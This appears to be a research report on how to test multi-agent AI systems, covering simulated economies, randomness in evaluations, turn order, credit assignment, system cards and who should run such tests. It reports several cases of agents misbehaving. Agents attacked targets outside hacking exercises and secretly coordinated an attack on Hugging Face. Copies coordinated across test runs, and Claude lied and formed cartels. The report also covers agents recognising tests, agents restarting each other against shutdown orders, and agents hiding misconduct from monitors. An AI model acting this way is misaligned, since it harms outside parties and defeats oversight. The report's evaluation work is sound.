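| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales (of 762) | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
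| Menu items whose price changed | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Revenue rose about 4.6-fold because 1.50 times as many businesses made sales and each sold 3.07 times as much. Hardly any of the extra revenue reached the workers, whose wages equalled 90% of revenue when there were few tourists and 20% when there were many. In a human town, busy owners would probably raise prices or pay more for staff.

Money given directly to agents hardly circulated either. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents and compared them with the other 80. Nearly two weeks later, the 20 still had 96.7% of the gift. In studies, people spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, although two weeks is a short time to spend one.

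A solo test would have found little wrong with these agents, because their economic actions, such as buying food or starting a shift, succeeded about 96% of the time. The problem was that they almost never changed prices, doing so about 18 times in some 28,000 actions in a typical run. A tester who already suspected this could check it with a single agent, by giving it a sold-out restaurant and seeing whether it raised its prices. But testers had to run the whole town to learn which missing action mattered and where the money stopped.

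The length of the test also affected the result. After two weeks, the agents' order from richest to poorest was almost the same as at the start, with a rank correlation of 0.964, where 1 means no change. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks (four runs) and 0.752 after 26 weeks (one run). A researcher who stopped at two weeks would have concluded that the town's wealth ranking was fixed, when it was changing slowly.

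The results also depend on which model runs the agents. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced it with another, gpt-oss-20b, every outcome they measured changed, and median wealth fell by 22.9%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, though only six pairs of runs tested this. The findings come from two small models in one invented economy, and a town of stronger models might behave quite differently.

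The town's design probably contributed to the fixed prices. Menus started with set prices, and nothing prompted owners to reconsider them. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but they did not test this. If wages then rose with the number of tourists, the problem would be that the agents had not thought to raise them, and a sentence in their instructions could fix it.

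## How can a result be repeated and traced to the agent?

To trace a result to one agent, testers have to change that agent, keep everything else the same, and repeat the test often enough to rule out chance. Otherwise the result could come from the agent's model, its instructions and tools, its partners, the order in which the agents act, or luck. In the simulated Nepalese town, for example, every outcome changed when the researchers switched the model for all 100 agents at once, so the comparison cannot show how one agent with the new model would have fared among agents with the old one.

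### Chance and small differences

Even an agent working alone gives noisy results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). When they scored an agent on a single run of each task, its score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. Published improvements of 2 or 3 points may therefore be noise.

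*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated the same configurations on four tasks. In 42% of the combinations of configuration and task, the agent finished some runs but not others. Differences between configurations explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores when failed runs counted.

Results from groups of agents are also noisy. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared nearly equivalent versions of a multi-agent system and found a gap of about 5 points over 200 paired runs, which could easily be chance. One batch of runs had shown an 18-point gap, but a second batch did not reproduce it. The paper concludes that such versions can differ by up to about 15 points, which is more than the gains reported for many new coordination methods.

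Removing randomness makes a run repeatable, but the result can still be fragile. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of models discuss 12 policy scenarios on a fully deterministic system. Exact reruns were identical, but small rewordings that kept the meaning often changed the final recommendation. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) examines how this can happen in a committee of five agents. When a model's two most likely next words are almost tied, a tiny change can swap them. The new word enters the shared transcript, where later agents may build on it. The paper does not claim that this happens only in groups, since a single agent also builds on its own earlier words.

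Testers therefore need to rerun the identical test to measure the system's randomness, and to rerun it with changes in wording that should not matter to see whether the result depends on them.

### Does the order of turns matter?

The largest reported effect of agent order comes from *Position* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Four agents assessed 5,760 invented credit applications in the roles of consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator and risk manager. Each agent saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. All four ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. Across all 24 possible orders, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4%, a spread of 59 percentage points. With 5,760 applications per order, chance would usually move the rate by only about a point.

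The size of this effect does not generalise well. The spread was 21.7 points with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and about 21 points with Qwen 2.5 72B over the eight orders tested. Bajaj and colleagues argue that order matters more in larger models, but these figures are evidence against that. Their main text also gives narrower ranges than their appendix, including 14 points for the larger models. Changing the order also changes which agent makes the final decision, so part of the spread may simply be the difference between a risk manager's decision and a consumer advocate's.

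In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) avoided this problem by letting every agent vote. Two copies of a weaker model debated multiple-choice questions with one stronger model for four rounds, and the majority answer won. The stronger agent spoke either first or last. Across ten pairings of models and four sets of questions, the stronger agent prevailed in 79.8% of disagreements when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

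These figures are compatible. The measure of influence covered only about 45% of the questions, so a 21-point shift affected roughly a tenth of all questions. The weaker agents were sometimes right, which further reduced the effect on accuracy.

In another debate system, described in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), accuracy was 87.2% with the usual order and 86.9% when software shuffled the agents for each question. The usual order was therefore about as accurate as an average order. The shuffled result combines good and bad orders, so it could hide differences between them.

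Order effects are therefore common enough to check for, but 59 points is an extreme case. Testers can try every order in a small group and a balanced selection in a larger one. For Qwen, Bajaj and colleagues chose eight orders in which each role came first and last at least twice each. Having the agents answer independently removes the effect of order but can cause other problems. When four Llama 3B agents did this and a fifth combined their answers, the group approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores.

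### Changing one agent at a time

The most direct way to measure an agent's effect is to replace it with a reference agent and compare the average results, as in the earlier measure of harm to co-players. Testers keep the partners, their instructions, the tools and the order the same. The partners must still be free to respond, because replaying their recorded messages would make the test static.

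Swapping in a company's new agent can also change both the model and the software around it, in which case the score reflects the combination. Xuan and colleagues therefore separate claims about a model, which require the same software for every model, from claims about a complete system. Testers can find out which part made the difference by running each model with each version of the software. CooperBench's comparison of frameworks, described earlier, shows how much the software can matter.

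Testers can also remove an agent without replacing it. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) does this during training, and uses the change in the group's performance to decide how much credit each agent gets. But removal can be misleading when agents do the same job. Suppose A and B can each write programs and C tests them, and the possible teams complete these shares of a set of tasks:

| Team | Tasks completed |
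|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 40% |
| C alone | 0% |
| A and B | 40% |
| A and C, or B and C | 70% |
| A, B and C | 70% |

Removing either programmer, A or B, from the full team changes nothing, because the other can do its work. Removing C lowers the score by 30 points. Judged by removal, neither programmer contributes anything, although the team would complete nothing if both were removed.

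The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by imagining that the agents join one at a time. Each agent gets credit for what it adds on joining, averaged over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 70 | 0 |
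| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 25 | 20 |

The three values add up to 70, the full team's result. For n agents, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the result of team S, |S| is its size, and the sum covers every team that does not include agent i. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) applies this to teams of language models. A negative value identifies an agent that makes the team's result worse.

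An agent's Shapley value still depends on who else is in the team. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) works through the two-agent case, which has only two joining orders to average. If B left the team in the example above, A would add 40 points when joining first and 70 when joining second, so A's value would rise from 25 to 55 even though A had not changed. A Shapley value divides credit within one team and does not measure skill in general.

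It also requires a result for every possible team, which means 7 teams for three agents and 1,023 for ten. Even the same team may get different results. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that performance depends on how work passes between agents and who can talk to whom, as well as on which agents are present. Testers have to fix these arrangements before they calculate credit.

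### Matching the group against a single agent

A group usually uses far more computation than an agent working alone, and a single agent can also do better with more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives an example from an earlier study of debate, averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer from one agent | 67.0% |
| Majority vote among five separate answers | 74.7% |
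| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |

Debate seems to add 4.5 points over a single answer, but it scores 3.1 points lower than a simple vote on the answers the five agents gave before the debate. The vote also needed less computation because it didn't require the debate.

How much computation the single agent should get depends on the claim. To show that communication helps, testers have to beat a method without communication that uses at least as much of the chosen resource, such as tokens. To show that it does not help, they need only find such a method that does as well with no more. If K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

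KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one prompt and answer. With three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, this comes to 6 + 3 = 9. Comparing the debate with a vote among three answers would therefore give the debate three times the budget.

When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, groups of agents lost 53 of their 123 apparent wins over a single answer once they were compared with a vote or similar baseline. Groups scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with repeated answers or a matched budget. These results are not representative of research in general, because six of the nine studies set out to check other people's claims. Most of the lost wins were also small enough to have been chance.

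Matching budgets is difficult. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) requested the same thinking budget for both sides because the token counts that providers report were unreliable. In one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a sequential system scored 46.2% and a single agent 33.3% with a budget of 100 tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the sequential system scored 50.7% and the single agent 55.1%. But at the smaller budget, the sequential system wrote 527 visible words and the single agent only 138, so the same requested budget did not hold them to the same amount of output. Anthropic's search for security flaws had a similar problem, since its group of agents had both a larger budget and more places to look.

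Testers also need to match the information available in the groups they compare. If every agent sees the same evidence, talking cannot add any, though it may help agents use what they have. If the evidence is divided among agents, the right comparison depends on what testers want to learn. They can test whether talking helps by comparing the group with agents that hold the same fragments but cannot talk, or whether dividing the work was sensible by comparing the group with one agent that sees everything.

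Sajjadi Mohammadabadi made both comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, in a hidden-profile task like Anthropic's. Debate reached 18.2% accuracy, compared with 7.7% for a vote among five agents that could not talk. One agent with all the evidence reached 92.5% and used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens. A third comparison replaced the agents' messages with messages about other questions, and debate accuracy rose to 24.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The improvement over voting therefore cannot be attributed to what the agents told each other. A stronger model might well use the messages better, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's version.

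### Four ways in which interaction can matter

A failure that occurs in a group of agents is not necessarily caused by the group. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and distinguished four cases. The table applies them to failures described earlier.

| Role of interaction | Example | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the failure unchanged | An agent gives private emails to a stranger | Test one agent alone and find the same failure at about the same rate |
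| It makes the failure worse | One agent adopts a harmful belief and spreads it | Test one agent alone and find a rarer or less serious failure |
| It causes the failure | Two agents that each obey a shutdown order keep restarting each other | Break the link between the agents and see the failure disappear |
| The failure has no meaning for one agent | Sellers fix prices | Keep the group and change how its members are related |

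In the last case, testers can take away the sellers' private channel, or give them different models, and see whether prices fall.

Few studies make these comparisons. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate multi-agent security. Of the 21 that studied failures a single agent could also have, only six tested a single agent. Of the 36 that studied failures without a single-agent counterpart, 12 varied the relation in question. (Some works studied both kinds of failure.) The others show that an attack can succeed against a group of agents, but not how the group contributed.

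A full log of a run may show that one agent received false information, a second saved it and a third then misused a tool. That does not prove the false information caused the misuse, because the third agent might have done so anyway. Yang and colleagues recommend mapping which events depended on which, then testing the suspected cause by replaying the run without it. Because runs vary by chance, testers would need to replay the run several times both with and without the suspected cause.

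### What a full test would cost

Suppose testers want to compare ten models in groups of four, using 20 scenarios and 30 runs of each. If a group may include several copies of the same model, the number of line-ups is

(10 + 4 − 1)! / (4! · 9!) = 715

The table shows how many runs, or episodes, different designs would need.

| Design | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Each model alone | 10 × 20 × 30 = 6,000 |
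| Every line-up of four | 715 × 20 × 30 = 429,000 |
| Every line-up with every assignment of places | 10,000 × 20 × 30 = 6,000,000 |
| Each model with 30 sampled sets of partners, once per scenario | 10 × 30 × 20 = 6,000 |

Testing every line-up takes about 72 times as many episodes as testing the models alone. Each episode also involves four agents, so the total work is at least 286 times as much if each agent does as much per episode as it would alone.

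The last design brings the number of episodes back to 6,000 by changing the partners in each run instead of repeating the same set. Testers should use the same 30 sets of partners for every model, so that no model has easier partners. This gives a fair estimate of how each model does on average, but it cannot separate the effect of particular partners from luck. It can also miss rare failures. If one set of partners in 100 causes a disaster, 30 random sets will miss it about 74% of the time. Testers looking for dangerous combinations should therefore choose some sets deliberately, such as groups of copies or groups with one selfish member.

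Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the number of runs from the size of the difference testers want to detect. With 600 independent runs per model and success rates near 50%, a standard comparison of two models has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 8 percentage points. Having the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,570 runs per model. Testing both models with the same partners may reduce the number of runs needed.

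### Partners, judges and agents that recognise a test

Repeating a test next year requires the same partner agents. Testers can freeze these partners by storing open models with their instructions and software, but a company may change or withdraw a model that testers can only reach over the internet. Frozen partners also become less like the agents in current use, and developers can tune their own agents to work with those particular partners. Updating the partners avoids both problems, but a higher score may then mean only that the partners have become easier to work with.

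Testers can keep a fixed set of partners for measuring progress and a changing set for checking that the progress is real. When they replace partners, they can run several older agents with both the old and the new ones. Since those agents have not changed, any consistent shift in their scores comes from the partners. However, one correction may not work for every agent, because new partners can help one and hurt another. Most tests also keep the group fixed during a run; in 42 of the 44 works Yang and colleagues examined, no agent could join or leave.

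Using a language model to judge the conversations creates a similar problem, because updating the judge can change the scores even if the agents behave the same. Xuan and colleagues warn that agents may adapt to the preferences of one judge or one kind of co-player, and recommend checking whether the conclusions hold with other judges and co-players. *Rollout Cards* (2026) proposes that researchers publish full records of their runs and the scoring rule. Others can then score the same runs with a different judge, and any change in the scores must come from the scoring. Stored runs are less useful for testing a new agent, because they cannot show how the co-players would have responded to it.

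An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It can recognise a multi-agent test from scripted partners, invented goods or a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat. Xuan and colleagues describe a related danger, that agents learn a simulator's regularities and exploit them. They suggest keeping scenarios private or refreshing them regularly, and examining unnaturally efficient runs more closely.

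Testers can check whether agents recognise a test by changing the clues while keeping the incentives the same. For example, they could run a pricing game in two versions, one with obviously artificial company names and one with realistic business records. If collusion is rarer in the artificial version, good conduct in that version is weak evidence of how the agents would behave in a real market. Equal rates are only weakly reassuring, because the agents may have recognised both versions as tests. In a group, one agent that recognises the test could also tell the others.

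### Proposed standards

In 2026, Xuan and colleagues proposed standards for designing interactive evaluations, including those with several agents:

- Specify the whole system under test, including its tools, memory and instructions, and state which records count as evidence for which claim.
- Describe the protocol, meaning the starting conditions, the permitted actions, what each agent can see, how co-players behave, and when a run stops or resets.
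- Disturb the test with unclear instructions, misleading feedback or co-players that adapt, and measure whether the agent recovers.
- Report what the agent achieved separately from how it did so and what risks it created.
- Share software and log formats without making every test use the same environment.

For tests with other agents, they also want researchers to state each agent's role, private information and hidden goals, and the rules for taking turns. Bajaj and colleagues want benchmarks to treat the order of agents and the way their answers are combined as part of the task, and to report scores for several arrangements. Yang and colleagues ask researchers to define what their results count. An "attack success rate" of 60% could be a share of messages, agents or whole runs, so two studies may report the same figure for different events.

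Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's reporting card has seven items, including the resources used by both sides and those used on designs that researchers tried and abandoned. If a report leaves out abandoned designs, a lucky result can look like progress. In a simulation with 20 group designs, none of which had a real advantage, testing without accounting for the search for the best one wrongly showed a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the procedure accounted for the search.

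Many published tests leave out basic details. Of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues examined, 32 reported which models they used and only 18 gave the exact number of agents.

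## When is a static test enough, and who runs the other kind?

A static test is enough when testers can predict from it how an agent will behave in use. They usually can if agents do separate jobs for one owner who checks the results. Prediction is much harder if the agents belong to different owners, share resources or deal with one another repeatedly. At the end of 2026, AI developers still publish far more static tests than multi-agent ones, and nobody is clearly responsible for testing agents from several companies together.

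### What static tests do well

Static tests are cheap enough to run on the many cases needed to measure rare behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to describe its abilities and risks, reports a test using 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write the next turn of every saved conversation. An automatic monitor then checked these turns for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It raised 34 flags for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for Sol (0.135%).

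If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Because both models faced the same conversations, the difference must come from the models themselves or from the standing instructions OpenAI gives each one. At these rates, a multi-agent test with 6,000 episodes per model, the size of the cheaper designs described earlier, would produce about four flags for Astra and eight for Sol, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

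The replay has limits. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap in flags remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks. Each model also wrote only one turn, so the test could not show how a colleague would have reacted or what the model would have done next.

If an agent fails when tested alone, other agents aren't needed to explain the failure. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so it is unclear whether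 it would do the same to real targets. But the comparison shows how much the wording mattered, which would have been harder to see with more agents in the test.

A static test can measure some social behaviour, as long as no other agent has to respond. OpenAI planted a message board containing unauthorised instructions that seemed to come from other agents. Both models tested, Sol and Astra, found it in almost every run. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. This is evidence that Astra is harder to recruit, but it doesn't show how Astra would respond to a live agent that changed its approach after being ignored. Anderson argues more generally that a solo test might provoke the same bad behaviour in one agent but cannot show how a larger group would develop.

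### When solo results carry over

Solo results are easiest to extend when agents work independently. Suppose that a thousand unconnected copies of Astra each do one task, with a 0.063% chance of a serious flag per task. The average number of flags is 0.63, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.00063)^1000 ≈ 47%

The calculation fails if the copies tend to misbehave together. In the extreme case, either all thousand fail or none does. The average number of failures is still 0.63, but it now comes from a 0.063% chance of a thousand failures at once, which could be far more dangerous. Anderson thinks developers underestimate this risk, because agents that share a codebase or read the same website can all encounter the same trigger for bad behaviour.

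Solo results can also be a good guide when one owner uses copies as tools on a job that divides easily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Ten copies working together scored 93.6%, only 3.1 points above the best single agent. The main gain was speed. Anthropic estimates that the team was 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with the same total limit of 10 million tokens, though the team cost more to run. Five copies were already 5.6 times as fast.

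A static test may not be enough even when a single party controls all the agents, because that party may be misusing them. According to Anderson, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave those tasks to other copies of Claude. Testing whether Claude refuses each task on its own would not have revealed their purpose.

Testers also have to make sure that agents in a solo test are actually working alone. In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and meant each to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts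 AI models. The agents got further together than they could have alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest, so their scores could no longer count as solo results.

This incident is poor evidence of how often ordinary agents would behave this way. Anderson notes that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models less likely to refuse hacking requests.

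Testing an agent alone is least useful when the outcome depends on how others respond. Agents with different owners can each follow their instructions and still clash, as Anthropic's three code-converting agents did. When agents share a resource, one agent's reasonable choice may be disastrous for the whole group, as in the overloaded job queue. Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can retaliate, build trust or learn to keep prices high.

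Even then, it makes sense to run the static tests first. An agent that attacks outsiders when it is alone has already failed, and testers can save the expensive group tests for agents that pass.

### What developers publish

In August 2026, Anderson wrote that the only multi-agent tests in system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card. This was nearly right, but the newsletter Natural 20 describes a multi-agent BrowseComp result of 93.3% in Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a month before the Opus 5 card. The table shows what the June card and three others measured.

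| Model and month of card | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Copies search the web together | 93.3% correct |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Copies search the web together | 93.6% correct |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Five copies rebuild a program | 2.2 times as fast as one |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Five copies rebuild a program | Twice as fast as one |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | One agent finds planted messages | Followed them in 0% of runs |

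The rebuilding test is ProgramBench, in which agents get a finished program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. The speeds in the table are for passing 60% of the hidden tests. Anthropic also tried a lead agent that could create its own helpers. This setup was slower than the five-agent team but reached the highest final score.

The fall from 2.2 to 2 does not show that the newer model is worse at teamwork. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 estimates speed differently, adjusting for the time agents spend waiting for one another. Anthropic advises readers to use its ProgramBench scores only to compare the arrangements with each other, partly because an older model took over some turns when safety filters were triggered.

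All of Anthropic's tests in the table put copies of one model to work on a shared goal. An owner can use them to judge whether extra agents are worth paying for, but not how the model treats a competitor or a stranger's agent. OpenAI used planted messages to test conduct towards outsiders, but no other agent was present. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from June also had a section on Vending-Bench, but the July and September cards do not. The developers' own tests therefore covered the easiest case, in which copies share an interest, much better than cases with mixed motives.

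### What governments ask for

Governments have started to map the problem, but the most detailed official document on it contains no requirements. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sorts deployments by how much common authority the agents are under. The last column of the table extends this scheme to testing.

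| Tier | Example | Who can set rules for every agent | Who could run a group test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An organisation's internal system for processing claims | The organisation | The organisation |
| Federated governance | A marketplace that several organisations share | The members, by agreement | The marketplace's operator |
| Open environments | Agents that meet on the public internet | Nobody | No obvious candidate |

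Reid and colleagues argue that each step down the table brings new kinds of failure and makes failures harder for any one organisation to remedy. An insurer can change or shut down all of its own agents, but it can't change a supplier's. They list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill. They aimed to show policymakers which risks nobody can currently deal with, and they leave others to decide what the law should require.

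Their scheme assumes that an organisation runs at least one of the agents. It therefore does not directly cover markets like Anthropic's Project Deal, where consumers' agents deal with each other, even though consumers are the least able to run their own tests.

Government institutes mostly test agents one at a time. In the UK institute's hacking exercises, for instance, other models only imitated the tools and network that Astra was using. According to Anderson, the institute nevertheless found copies of Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs, and using accounts that other copies had created.

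### Testing the rules instead of the agents

A government or platform may care less about any particular agent than about whether its own rules can withstand many of them. Testers can check this by keeping the rules fixed, such as those of a voting system, scientific peer review or a market, and varying the agents, including some instructed to cause damage. Tewolde and colleagues did something similar when they compared contracts, mediators and repeated games using the same six models, though they didn't include agents instructed to cause damage.

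Majority voting is a simple case. Suppose that a share s of the voters are saboteurs who always choose the worse option, and that each of the others independently chooses the better one with probability q. In a large group, the better option wins if

(1 − s) · q > ½, which means s < 1 − 1/(2q)

The vote can withstand up to about 29% saboteurs if honest voters are right 70% of the time, and up to about 44% if they are right 90% of the time. So the institution's strength depends partly on its members' skill, which a solo test can measure.

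The formula assumes that honest voters make mistakes independently. If they are copies of one model and all get the same 30% of questions wrong, a thousand of them are no more reliable than one. Discussion before the vote could also help or hurt, as it did in Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment. Only a group test can measure these effects. Running the same agents under several sets of rules, such as direct votes and elected representatives, would show how much the rules contribute.

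Producing convincing saboteurs is the hard part. A model trained to be helpful may drift back towards cooperating, which would make the institution look stronger than it is. Better saboteurs would make the test more informative, but their instructions would also be useful to real attackers.

### Who should test agents from several companies?

Anyone who pays for access can test released models from different companies together, as Andon Labs did with its rival vending machines and Game Arena does with chess and poker. But outsiders usually lack the unreleased models, the private instructions and tools that companies add, and the records of what agents did in real use.

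The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows how much depends on a company's consent. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 worth of model access to study roughly one week of activity by its agents. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine, and they had to go back for a fuller set of records after noting that the earlier ones were incomplete. To study agents from two companies, they would have needed consent from both.

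Tests before a release can be even more rushed. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

Developers have the best access to their own agents but little reason to check whether they harm other people's agents, since customers will complain if their agent loses money but probably not if it overcharges strangers. A marketplace operator is better placed to run these tests because it can see both sides of every deal and refuse entry to agents that fail. It may be biased if it earns more when there is more trading, so it should publish how the gains were divided.

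A publicly funded institute seems best placed to test agents that meet outside any platform. No company is responsible for every combination of agents, and few would pay to discover that their own product causes trouble for others. The institute would need a legal right to access the necessary models and records, or lasting agreements with developers, because it could not repeat the same tests on each new generation of agents if it relied on occasional invitations.

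### Does competitive training make agents ruthless?

Developers can use a multi-agent test to train a model as well as to measure it, but some evidence suggests that such training can make the model behave worse. Anderson reports that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents. Anthropic blamed this training, together with training on business tasks, and left both out when it trained Claude Opus 4.8.

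Anderson writes that the bad behaviour then disappeared, but the Andon Labs results described earlier show only a partial, temporary improvement. The change in training probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because a new model usually differs from the last in many other ways.

Competition rewards ruthlessness only if ruthless behaviour raises an agent's score. An agent trained to maximise its bank balance, for example, has an incentive to fix prices. Another model could monitor agents and penalise misconduct, but Anderson warns that if misconduct still improves the score, training will also favour agents that hide it from the monitor.

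Training agents to cooperate has risks too. OpenAI believes its agents followed one another into the Hugging Face attack partly because it had trained models to take orders from a coordinating agent. Rewarding each member of a team for its apparent contribution could also encourage agents to claim credit for others' work or hide their own so that nobody can copy it.

Developers should therefore keep the scenarios they use for testing out of training. After any multi-agent training, they should check whether an agent that has become tougher with rivals has started to cheat them, and whether one that has become a better teammate now follows bad suggestions. Avoiding competitive training also has a drawback, because agents in real markets will meet others that try to exploit them.
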